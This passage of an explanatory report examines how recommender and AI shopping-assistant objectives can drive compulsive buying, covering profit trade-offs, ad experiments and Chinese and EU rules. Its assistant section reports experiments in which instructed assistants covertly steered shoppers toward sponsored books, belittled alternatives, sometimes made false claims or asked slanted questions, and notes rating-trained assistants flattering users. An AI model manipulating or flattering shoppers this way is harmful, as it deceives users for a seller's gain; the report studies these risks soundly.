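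An average can hide harm to a small group of customers. To check for this, a shop can test the system on pairs of invented customer histories that differ only in signs of vulnerability, such as repeated late-night orders. If the system recommends more flash sales to the vulnerable customer in each pair, the shop has found a problem without waiting for real customers to regret their purchases.

### Signals that stop working

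An early signal can predict benefit well until a system starts to maximise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity after 7 days and activity after 60 days. If the platform then sends a notification every 7 days, it will raise activity after 7 days without necessarily raising activity after 60.

The same could happen to the shop that measures use in the second week. Suppose second-week use rises from 60% to 70% only because the new ranking favours gadgets that send reminders. The extra 10% of buyers open the gadget's app once and are still 3 worse off after six months. The average gain stays at 2.4, but the index predicts 3.3. The prediction is too high because buyers in the old records used products that were useful to them, while some buyers now use them because of the reminders.

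Chance can have a similar effect. If a shop sells 10,000 products that each satisfy half their buyers, and it has ten answers for each, about ten products will have ten positive answers out of ten by luck alone (10,000 × 0.5¹⁰). A system that ranks by average answer will put them at the top, although only about half of their next buyers will be satisfied.

After each large change to the ranking, the shop can detect both problems by comparing the predicted gain with what new buyers say six months later, both in the group that sees the new ranking and in a holdout group that doesn't. If the predictions become too optimistic only under the new ranking, the signal has probably stopped working. Sigerson and colleagues also report that surrogates generally work well only for changes similar to the ones used to build them, so a shop should not use an index built from a test of notifications to judge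 a new ranking.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

Even a campaign meant to improve wellbeing can give a recommender new information about how to hold people's attention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform in spring 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

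The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, while the effect on total use had disappeared.

According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their response to the sleep videos revealed this preference, and the system changed what it showed them. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their recommendations rose by 3.9% and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. In general, categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

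The researchers could not fully rule out that the celebrity videos also worked as advertising for the platform. They did not measure sleep or wellbeing, or test a shop. But a shop could have the same problem. If a fashion influencer urged customers to wait a day before buying, the recommender might learn which customers respond to the influencer and show them more of the clothes the influencer wears.

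A shop could detect this by tracking both what it recommends and what customers buy for several weeks after a campaign. It could also randomly split the customers who see the campaign into two groups and keep one group's responses out of the system's training data. If late-night orders stayed high only in the group whose responses were used for training, the cause would be what the recommender had learned rather than the message itself.

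## Whether a wellbeing objective costs the seller money

A shop that stops promoting the flash-sale gadget gives up sales today. Optimists say it gets the money back later because satisfied customers stay. Amazon's *Corporate governance*, a message to shareholders, describes shareholders' long-term interests as "tightly linked to the interests of our customers". If that is right, a wellbeing objective would add little to one that takes long-run profit into account.

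In *Value-Aware Recommendation*, a doctoral thesis on recommenders that take profit into account, De Biasio writes that pleasing users raises profit in some cases but in many others only partly benefits the business, for example because the products people want earn the company nothing.

### What a lost customer costs

The answer depends partly on how many customers a disappointing product drives away. Suppose a shop shows each customer one product a month, and production costs are again zero. The durable pan brings in 2.00 per showing and the gadget 3.00. If the same share of the remaining customers leaves every month,

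revenue over a customer's lifetime = revenue per month / share leaving per month

If 5% of the customers who see pans leave each month, each is worth 2.00 / 0.05 = 40 to the shop. The gadget earns more than the pan as long as fewer than 7.5% of the customers who see gadgets leave each month. If 10% leave, each is worth only 3.00 / 0.10 = 30, and the pan is the better choice for both the shop and the buyer.

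But the gadget stays ahead on total revenue for 21 months, so it would come out ahead in a three-month test that counted only sales.

### A simulation of lost trust

Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, simulated how customers lose trust in a seller that puts profit first. Their seller offers 9,742 films to 610 simulated customers, whose tastes come from real film ratings. In each of 1,000 rounds, it recommends ten films to every customer, who buys at most one. It ranks the films by

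score = ω × predicted rating + (1 − ω) × profit

A purchase counts as a good experience if the film is among the best quarter of those the customer has not yet bought, and as a bad one otherwise. Films far above or below that threshold count for more. Trust is good experience as a share of all experience, and in the basic version it is also the probability that the customer buys in each round.

| Strategy | ω | Total profit compared with ranking by ratings alone |
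|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1 | – |
| Mostly ratings | 0.9 | about 20% higher |
| Equal weight | 0.5 | about 20% higher |
| Profit only | 0 | about 26% lower |

The profit-only and equal-weight strategies earned the most at first, but their lead shrank as customers stopped buying. With "mostly ratings", the probability of buying rose to between 0.8 and 0.85. Equal weight produced a similar total profit but much lower trust by the end. When customers had higher expectations, "mostly ratings" finished ahead.

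In another version, customers also considered the seller's reputation on social media. As reputation mattered more, "mostly ratings" kept its 20% lead over ratings alone, while the lead for "equal weight" shrank from 15% to 9%.

These results support giving customers most of the weight, but not all of it. A seller that ignored profit completely would earn about 17% less than one using the best strategy.

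The simulation probably exaggerates how quickly pursuing profit alone backfires. Ghanem and colleagues assigned profits to films at random, so the profit-only seller was in effect recommending random films. A real shop with a purchase objective recommends things people are likely to buy, so it would lose their trust more slowly. But the simulated customers could not switch to a competitor, and switching would have cost the profit-only seller more money. They also bought less after bad experiences, whereas real compulsive buyers often don't.

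### Advertising at Google and Facebook

Technology companies face a similar trade-off when they decide how many advertisements to show. More ads bring in money immediately, but users may learn to ignore them. The best experiments on this trade-off come from web search and social media, not shopping.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning. For about three months, two groups of users saw different ads, or one group saw more ads than the other. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned. To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the new ads to a fresh random group each day and compared its clicks with those of people who had seen them for weeks.

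In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to put more emphasis on users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

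A newer experiment suggests that this result does not apply everywhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users and hid 82% of the ads that one group would have seen. That group spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the effect on its overall activity was still very small after nineteen weeks.

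The researchers also cite a nine-year Facebook experiment with a similar result. Halving the number of ads would raise the time people spend on Facebook by an estimated 7%. They would still see 47% fewer ads in total, so Facebook would lose nearly half its advertising revenue unless advertisers paid more for each ad.

The quality of the ads mattered more than their number. For another group, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced the ads Facebook had chosen with ads meant for other people. In the long run, this group spent 13% less time on Facebook.

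Both companies therefore had a reason to show more relevant ads, but only Google clearly gained from showing fewer. This is only partly reassuring for shoppers. A shop may lose customers if it recommends things they don't want, but people do want the gadget when they see it, so relevance alone gives the shop no reason to stop showing it.

### Evidence from retailers

Retailers have published less about whether looking after customers is profitable. Wayfair's personalised rankings increased repeat purchases, but nobody asked the customers whether they were satisfied. Amazon (2026) says it made its ads more relevant, and that the share of ad clicks leading to a purchase grew by 24% between 2021 and 2025. That growth is good for advertisers, but the figure, like Wayfair's, measures purchases rather than wellbeing.

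Amazon was responding to a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In an earlier lawsuit, the FTC alleged that Amazon had knowingly made its shop worse because doing so was profitable. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos told executives to "accept more defects", meaning ads with little or no relevance to the shopper's search. The FTC claims that Amazon gained more revenue from ads than it lost by giving shoppers a worse experience.

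These allegations have not yet gone to trial. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the trial should start in late March 2027.

Advertising could make it profitable for a marketplace to show irrelevant products. Suppose an irrelevant ad costs the marketplace 0.20 in lost sales and future visits. A shop with no advertising income would not show that product, but if an advertiser pays the marketplace 0.30 to show it, the marketplace still gains 0.10.

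### When the best customer is a compulsive buyer

The optimistic claim is weakest for compulsive buyers, because they may spend a lot and keep coming back. In the earlier example, a shopper vulnerable to flash sales brings in 9.00 each time the shop shows them the gadget. If 10% of these shoppers leave each month, each brings in an average of 90 before leaving, compared with 40 if the shop shows them pans and 5% leave each month. Showing pans would earn more only if over 22.5% of the shoppers who saw gadgets left each month.

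Returns and unpaid bills would reduce the 90, but they would have to take more than 55% of the revenue before the pan earned more. A system that ranks customers by predicted lifetime value could therefore put compulsive buyers near the top and send them the most offers. If the shop planned further ahead, it would have a reason to keep these customers from going bankrupt, but not to help them stop buying compulsively.

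Shops do not normally publish how much of their revenue comes from compulsive buyers, but the example suggests what protecting these customers might cost. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 customers are vulnerable. If the shop shows gadgets to them and pans to everyone else, its customers are worth 42,500 in total. If it shows pans to everyone, they are worth 40,000, or about 6% less.

The shop would recover that 6% if the share of other customers who leave each month fell from 5% to about 4.7%. That is a small change, but these customers see pans either way, so they have no direct reason to become more loyal. They would have to hear that the shop treats vulnerable people well, and care about it. Personalisation makes them less likely to find out, because customers don't see what the shop shows other people.

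### How competition can make services more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows why competition can make the problem worse, even though customers could move to a shop that treats them better. Its model covers free services that earn money from users' time, such as social media and games. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worse for the user overall, but makes each extra minute more attractive to someone who has already joined. Users know this when they decide which platforms to join, and then divide a limited amount of time between them.

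In one of their examples, the benefit of using a platform is

benefit = 1 − e^(−(time − addictiveness))

and each unit of time costs the user 0.5. The table solves this example for users with little time and users with more.

| Time available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

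A user with only 0.5 units of time would spend all of it on a single platform anyway, so a monopolist has nothing to gain from being addictive. With two platforms, each can take time from the other by becoming a little more addictive. Both do this until the user is about to give one of them up. Each still ends up with half the user's time, so both earn the same as if they had kept addictiveness at zero. At zero, the user's benefit would have been 0.19.

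When the user has more time available, a monopolist uses addictiveness to increase total use until the user gets no benefit. Competition helps in this case because the user can turn down one platform and spend the time on the other.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that have to spend money to become more addictive. If this costs enough, they all earn more when a shared limit stops them from competing this way. A company may therefore lose money if it is the only one to adopt a wellbeing objective, even if the industry would gain if every company adopted one.

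In the model of *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a platform can respond to a rival's more addictive content by showing fewer ads so that people use the platform more.

For shops, the closest equivalent to users' limited time is shoppers' limited budgets. If shoppers already spend all they can afford, a shop can grow only by taking sales from other shops, and tempting offers are one way to do it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users know how addictive each platform is before they join, but a compulsive buyer may not see the harm coming or may be unable to stay away. The risk of losing such customers would therefore do less to restrain shops.

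### Which objective suits which seller

The conflict between profit and wellbeing can differ among a shop's customers. Without its countdown clock, the gadget brings in 1.60 per showing, less than the pan's 2.00. Profit and wellbeing then favour the same product, so the shop can rank by revenue. Occasional surveys of buyers would still be worthwhile, because a new sales feature could bring the conflict back.

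With the clock, and with 10% of ordinary customers leaving each month if they see gadgets, profit and wellbeing conflict only in the short run. The shop needs an objective that counts long-run profit, and experiments long enough to show which customers it loses. It does not have to value wellbeing for its own sake. However, a longer horizon can encourage a system to build up demand for harmful products, as with the tempting product T, so the shop should check that its customers stay because they are satisfied.

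For vulnerable shoppers, the conflict between revenue and wellbeing lasts as long as most of them keep coming back. To protect them, the shop has to give enough weight to the buyer's gain or set a limit that revenue cannot override. Either choice costs it money, so its owners must accept the loss or a regulator must make it more expensive to leave these shoppers unprotected.

How a company earns its money affects which of these conflicts it faces. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed fee regardless of use have no reason to make their services addictive. A shop that sold everything at cost and made its money from membership fees would be in a similar position, but most subscription shops don't work this way. Amazon, for example, earns money from members' purchases as well as their Prime fees. According to the FTC's Prime complaint, membership cost $139 a year and brought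 in $25 billion annually. The fees give Amazon a reason to keep members, including those who have forgotten to cancel.

Fixed fees are not always better for users either. In the example with 0.5 units of time, if the user loses nothing by spending time on the platforms, two free platforms give the user a benefit of 0.36, compared with 0.34 for two that charge. The free platforms are slightly addictive, but this reduces the user's benefit by less than the fees would.

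Marketplaces that sell advertising are more likely to face a lasting conflict between profit and shoppers' wellbeing, because advertisers may pay them enough to make up for the customers they lose by neglecting it. An independent adviser who charges shoppers a fixed fee has the least to lose from a wellbeing objective, because the fee is the same whether or not they buy. An adviser who takes a commission on each sale has much the same incentives as a shop.

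## AI assistants that advise and buy

An AI assistant can choose which products to show, ask what the shopper needs, give reasons for and against each product, and in some cases place the order. A goal of maximising purchases could therefore influence which questions the assistant asks, which drawbacks it mentions and when it offers to place the order.

The US National Retail Federation found that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (NPR, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026). Most people who use AI shopping assistants still check the recommendations before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, 2026).

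### How the assistants earn money

OpenAI has tried several ways of making money from shopping in ChatGPT. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving the chat. Merchants paid a fee, which OpenAI said did not affect the results (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift*, 2025). OpenAI later dropped Instant Checkout and sent buyers to retailers' own apps and websites (The Keyword, *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*).

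Advertising has lasted longer. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the US on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it matches ads to the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. It promises that ads are labelled and separate from the answers, and that they don't influence them. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

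The way ChatGPT advertisers pay has also changed. At launch they paid $60 per thousand views and had to spend at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August most campaigns used either per-click pricing or bidding aimed at a particular outcome. When that outcome is a sale, the advertising system has something close to a purchase objective, even if the assistant's answers are not optimised for purchases.

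OpenAI said during the test that it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as mental health. This could protect someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't stop buying clothes, but it would do less for them the next day, when they ask only for a new coat.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents buy things for users. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. Wallet is available first to US subscribers on the Pro plan, which has no ads. For these customers, OpenAI is paid much like an adviser who charges a fixed fee, though it could later start taking a cut.

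Amazon's shopping assistant belongs to the shop itself, which profits when people buy, whether or not the assistant shows ads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million people used the assistant within a year. Some customers can now text it to reorder products, track prices or buy something. Amazon has not said whether the replies will contain ads, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*.

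Some sellers also have their own assistants inside ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) describes "Business Agents" that answer questions on behalf of US shops and online services. A shopper may therefore talk to both a general assistant and a seller's assistant in the same app.

### An experiment with a persuasive bookseller

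Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far an assistant can steer people's choices. They ran two experiments in January and February 2026, with hypotheses registered in advance. The 2,012 participants, all Americans who regularly read e-books, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40.

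The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an assistant based on one of five leading language models. In one of these groups, the assistant placed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones.

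| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The share was barely higher with the search page, and the neutral chat did not differ significantly from the search page. Most of the increase in sponsored choices therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than from the conversation. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

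Labelling sponsored products did little to stop people choosing them. Participants in the fourth group received a warning that the assistant would promote some products, and they saw the word "Sponsored" beside those products. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people can learn from a label which product has a sponsor, but not that the assistant's reasons are one-sided.

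Telling the assistant to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but also made its bias harder to notice. Only 14.6% of people in that group reported noticing any.

The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by making the others look worse. In the openly persuasive version, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and often added warnings about the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant gave more of these warnings or described the other books more flatly. This is only a correlation, because the assistants adapted their tactics to each person. The assistants also occasionally made false claims.

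### What a satisfaction score would have missed

People who talked to an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it in the next month.

A company that used reported satisfaction at the end as its wellbeing objective would therefore have preferred the persuasive assistant to the search page, even though the assistant steered most people towards randomly chosen books. Asking about fit would not have revealed the steering either, since the answers did not differ. The researchers could detect it only because they had assigned the sponsorship at random.

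The researchers also offered participants $1 instead of the book. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points in the neutral chat and 1.2 points with search. About 35% had kept the book at first, so a net fall of 5 points is about one in seven of them.

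Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still kept it after the reveal. Another possible explanation is that people lost little by being steered. The assistant picked from books that matched the person's request, all from readers' lists of the best books of a decade. Most participants preferred $1 to a book that costs about $7, so many may not have cared much which book they chose. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a 5-percentage-point difference in the share who kept the book before the reveal.

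People might resist persuasion more strongly when buying a product such as a mattress, where a bad choice matters more, but they would also lose more if the persuasion worked. A shop could measure the loss by asking the delayed question of both these buyers and others whose assistant had nothing to promote.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But the experiment shows that people can be content with an assistant that is steering them, so trust and satisfaction scores cannot rule out steering. The experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT steers people this way, because OpenAI's ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers.

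Anderson and colleagues describe a similar problem with assistants that give life advice. Developers often train them on people's ratings of single replies, which encourages agreement, but the harm may build up over many conversations. A shopper who says they have had a bad week and deserve a treat might give a high rating to an assistant that agrees, and the rating could be just as high for the tenth treat of the month as for the first.

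The book experiment shows that an assistant can change which product people choose. It did not test whether an assistant can make people buy more, or buy compulsively, because everyone chose exactly one book in a single session and spent none of their own money. For a compulsive buyer, the effect on how much they buy matters more, because being persuaded to buy an extra product usually does more harm than being persuaded to buy a different one.

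### Steering by the choice of question

An assistant can also steer a shopper through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Li (2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on another feature, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, leaving out the feature on which pair A is better.

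One simulated shopper cares most about comfort. Another cares most about the feature that the assistant's question left out, but still prefers comfort to battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort" and get pair B, which is the right recommendation given that answer. But for the second shopper, pair B scores only 0.525, while pair A would have scored 0.760.

Li used 40 simulated cases to test whether the wording of a question can steer a recommender towards a sponsored product. A language model wrote the question, and a separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsor, chose the product. With a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. This rose to 70% when Li told the language model to leave out the rival product's main strength. Twelve of the 40 simulated shoppers ended up worse off than with the neutral question, and none ended up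 better off.

Li also tested a milder instruction, telling the model only that the platform would benefit from one product and that it should still be helpful. This changed no choices, so the study doesn't show that a financial interest alone makes assistants ask slanted questions. The study also used invented shoppers and preferences.

However, training could have the same effect as the stronger instruction, though Li did not test this. If asking about comfort leads to more sales of expensive headphones, a system that learns from purchases would come to ask about comfort more often, even if nobody told it to hide anything.

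The study also suggests that auditors need to check an assistant's questions as well as its recommendations. Another AI model examined 20 of the slanted conversations and judged every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five left the shopper clearly worse off. When it judged whether the assistant's question covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20 conversations.

### Auditing advice that keeps changing

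In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the product advice of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They collected 117 product questions that real people had asked chatbots, and asked each service every question three times.

The services differed most in how they presented their advice. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference ("my pick") in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. All three usually asked the user a question as well, which creates many opportunities for the kind of steering that Li describes.

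ChatGPT sounded confident, but its advice changed when the researchers repeated a question. On average, only 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. If each answer named five products, they would share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

Variation in an assistant's advice makes commercial bias hard to detect, though it is not necessarily bad, since several phones may be equally good. Suppose an auditor suspects that a phone appears more often in ChatGPT's answers when its maker is advertising there. If the phone normally appears in 20% of answers and advertising raises this to 30%, the auditor would need about 290 answers with the advertising and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

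Auditors also need to test the version that shoppers use, even though the same companies' models are easier to test automatically through the programming interface for developers. For identical questions, the websites cited by the two versions of ChatGPT overlapped by only 12% on average. The audit did not test whether advertising influenced the answers, and it covered only single questions from users who were not logged in.

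### An agent that works for the buyer

A shopping agent could also protect people from pressure from shops. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, notes that agents can compare prices across sellers, track discounts, sort through thousands of reviews and read the small print. Most people don't have time to do this when buying a pan. An agent could also keep to a monthly budget, remind buyers that they already own something similar, or advise them to buy nothing.

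An agent could also wait before placing an order. In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 shoppers who see the flash-sale gadget buy it, and each loses 8, for a total loss of 120. Only 8 would buy it without the countdown clock, so the total loss would fall to 64 if an agent held each order until the clock had run out and then asked the shopper again. But waiting could also make shoppers miss good purchases. If one of the five people who would have bought the durable pan forgot about it, they would miss a gain of 15. An agent could reduce this risk by waiting only when a shop uses a countdown, and never for household refills.

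Shoppers may want different kinds of help for different purchases. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether an assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. A shopper could have the assistant reorder washing powder without comment but question any clothes order over 50.

Such an agent would itself need to resist the shop's influence. Li cites two experiments on AI shopping agents. Wadi and Ma found that an agent's assigned role can create a bias towards sponsored products. Allouah and colleagues found that agents respond differently to sponsored labels and to a platform's endorsement. Developers would therefore have to check what an agent chooses, as well as tell it to serve the buyer.

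Li also tested a safeguard in the simulation. The recommender accepted a choice only if the shopper could not lose much by it, whatever their unstated preferences. Otherwise, it asked a second, neutral question. This almost eliminated the harm from slanted questions, but worked no better than asking a neutral question at the start. A loyal agent may therefore do better to begin with a neutral question than to add a complicated check afterwards.

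None of these tests measured whether real buyers were better off months later. Researchers could adapt the book experiment to do this by having participants spend their own money, letting one group's agent recommend buying nothing, and later asking everyone about regret and debt.

Even a good agent may not have access to the shops its user wants. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Sellers may have legitimate reasons for blocking agents, such as preventing fraud. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also called outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". But if large shops admit only their own assistants, many people will get their advice from the company that profits from the sale.

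### Delegation and the pause before paying

Like one-click checkout, an agent that completes purchases removes some of the steps at which a shopper might change their mind. The shopper may not even need to visit the online shop, so someone who buys compulsively at night could order with a single text message.

For now, ChatGPT Wallet users review the items, total and card before each purchase, then approve the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. This shows that they agreed, but it takes only a moment, so an urge to buy may not have time to pass. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases completely, within limits they set on spending, product categories or time periods.

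Full delegation could help some shoppers, because someone who asks an agent to restock the kitchen never sees the countdown clocks and flash sales. Spending limits set in advance could also prevent purchases that the person would regret, if the limits were as hard to override as those in the phone experiment. They would do much less for a compulsive buyer who could lift them with one message to the agent.

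Delegating shopping to an AI can also remove part of what people enjoy about it. Bartholomew points out that looking forward to a purchase can bring more happiness than the purchase itself, and that choosing a gift shows care for the other person. People may gladly let an agent buy washing powder but want to choose a birthday present themselves. In a Bain & Company survey that Bartholomew cites, most consumers said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own.

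Mastercard reports that its assistant, Shopping Muse, turns 15% to 20% more visits into purchases than ordinary search does. Those extra buyers may have found something they needed, or the assistant may have talked them into buying. Bartholomew also notes research suggesting that AI agents can make people less likely to return what they buy. The products may suit them better, but the book experiment raises the possibility that the assistant gave them convincing reasons to keep something they did not need.

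## Legal limits on designs that drive compulsive spending

Protecting compulsive buyers can cost a shop money, so some shops may do it only if the law requires it. A law can restrict the shop's interface, which is everything the shopper sees and clicks, such as countdown clocks, reward games and checkout buttons, or the objective function, which shoppers never see. Most rules that bear on compulsive spending cover the interface, but China has a rule about the model itself.

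### China's ban on models that lead to excessive consumption

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires companies to check their models, data and results regularly. It also forbids models that break the law or violate ethics, for example "by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption".

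Because the ban applies to the model, it can cover what a system learns to do. A shop with no countdown clocks or games might still break the rule if its system learned which customers can't stop ordering and sent them the most offers. It is less clear whether the shop must have intended this. A system that maximises purchases can strengthen a buying habit without anyone planning it, but the Chinese verb that DigiChina translates as "leading" can also mean "inducing" or "enticing", which may imply intent.

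The article does not define "excessive" either. The 2021 draft used "high-value consumption" instead, and IAPP's *China's draft algorithm regulations* noted that this term was also unclear. The new wording suits compulsive buying better, because a limit on high-value consumption could apply to a wealthy household furnishing a new home but not to someone who compulsively orders cheap gadgets. But whether spending is excessive depends on a person's income and self-control, which a shop can't determine from its order log.

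When a company breaks Article 8, regulators can issue a warning and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend its "information updates" and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. The fine would be negligible for a large marketplace, but the suspension could cost it far more if it stopped sellers from listing new products.

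Other articles give shoppers some control. Companies must publish the purpose and main workings of their recommendation systems and let users turn off either personalisation or the recommendations altogether. They may not use a customer's buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. In 2026, Chinese ministries went further by asking platforms to give product quality more weight in the ranking score itself.

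### The Digital Services Act and Shein

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the objective function less directly, by requiring the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including through their recommender systems, and to take reasonable measures against them. A platform might therefore have to change a purchase objective that contributed to compulsive buying. But the platform itself assesses the risks and chooses the measures, at least until the European Commission objects. Amazon, for example, argued in its assessment that customers who lose trust will shop elsewhere.

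The DSA also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and the largest platforms must offer at least one version that does not use profiling. A shop might list past purchases, popularity and price. Shoppers would then know roughly what affects the ranking, but might not learn what the system maximises.

Turning off profiling may not help vulnerable shoppers either. In the earlier example, one shopper in twenty buys the flash-sale gadget with probability 0.45 and the rest with probability 0.15. Without profiling, the system has to use the average probability, 0.165, for every shopper. The expected revenue per showing is then 3.30 for the gadget and 2.00 for the durable pan, so a system that maximises revenue shows everyone the gadget.

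Turning profiling off becomes useful if the objective also counts the buyer's gain. If the gain has the same weight as revenue, the gadget scores 1.98 and the pan 2.75 without profiling. Vulnerable shoppers who turn profiling off would then see the pan instead of the gadget, which the personalised system would still show them. How much opting out protects people therefore depends on the objective, which the disclosure rules let the shop choose.

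On 17 February 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Shein, an online marketplace best known for cheap clothes. According to the Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case covers illegal products, the transparency of Shein's recommender systems, and addictive design, including points and rewards for engagement. The Commission says that addictive features could harm users' wellbeing and weaken consumer protection. Opening proceedings does not mean it has found a breach.

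The case could show how far the DSA can limit recommenders designed to maximise purchases. If the Commission treats the points as the risk and the recommender only as a disclosure problem, Shein could remove the points, publish a fuller list of parameters and leave its ranking unchanged. The Commission could instead investigate whether the recommender directs more offers to people who are losing control of their spending, which would be much harder to determine but would address the harm more directly.

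### Temu's games and pressure messages

Ordinary consumer law has already changed the interface of another large marketplace. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) describes commitments that national consumer authorities accepted from Temu on 26 November 2026. Temu agreed to end "almost sold out" messages and other pressure selling on its main page and product listings, as well as games that people had to play to enter the marketplace, such as spinning a wheel. The commitments also apply to future designs, and if Temu breaks them, authorities can fine it 4% or more of its annual turnover in the countries concerned.

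This case is separate from Temu's cases about illegal products. Those led to a €200 million fine in May 2026 and to the Commission's preliminary finding of 17 November that Temu does too little to keep illegal or unsafe goods off its marketplace.

Removing a pressure message can change a ranking even if the objective stays the same. Without its countdown clock, the gadget earns less than the pan from most shoppers, so a system that maximises revenue switches to the pan. Vulnerable shoppers may not benefit. If their probability of buying falls in the same proportion, from 0.45 to 0.24, the gadget still brings in 4.80 from them, more than twice as much as the pan.

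Temu also promised easier returns and refunds within 14 days. This helps buyers directly and could also improve a ranking that counts returns, because the system would have a better record of which products people regret.

But the commitment on games covers only games that people were forced to play. A shop that aims to maximise purchases would still have a reason to offer optional games, or to test new features until one raised sales as much as the old ones did.

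### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to consider it. Its rules would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.

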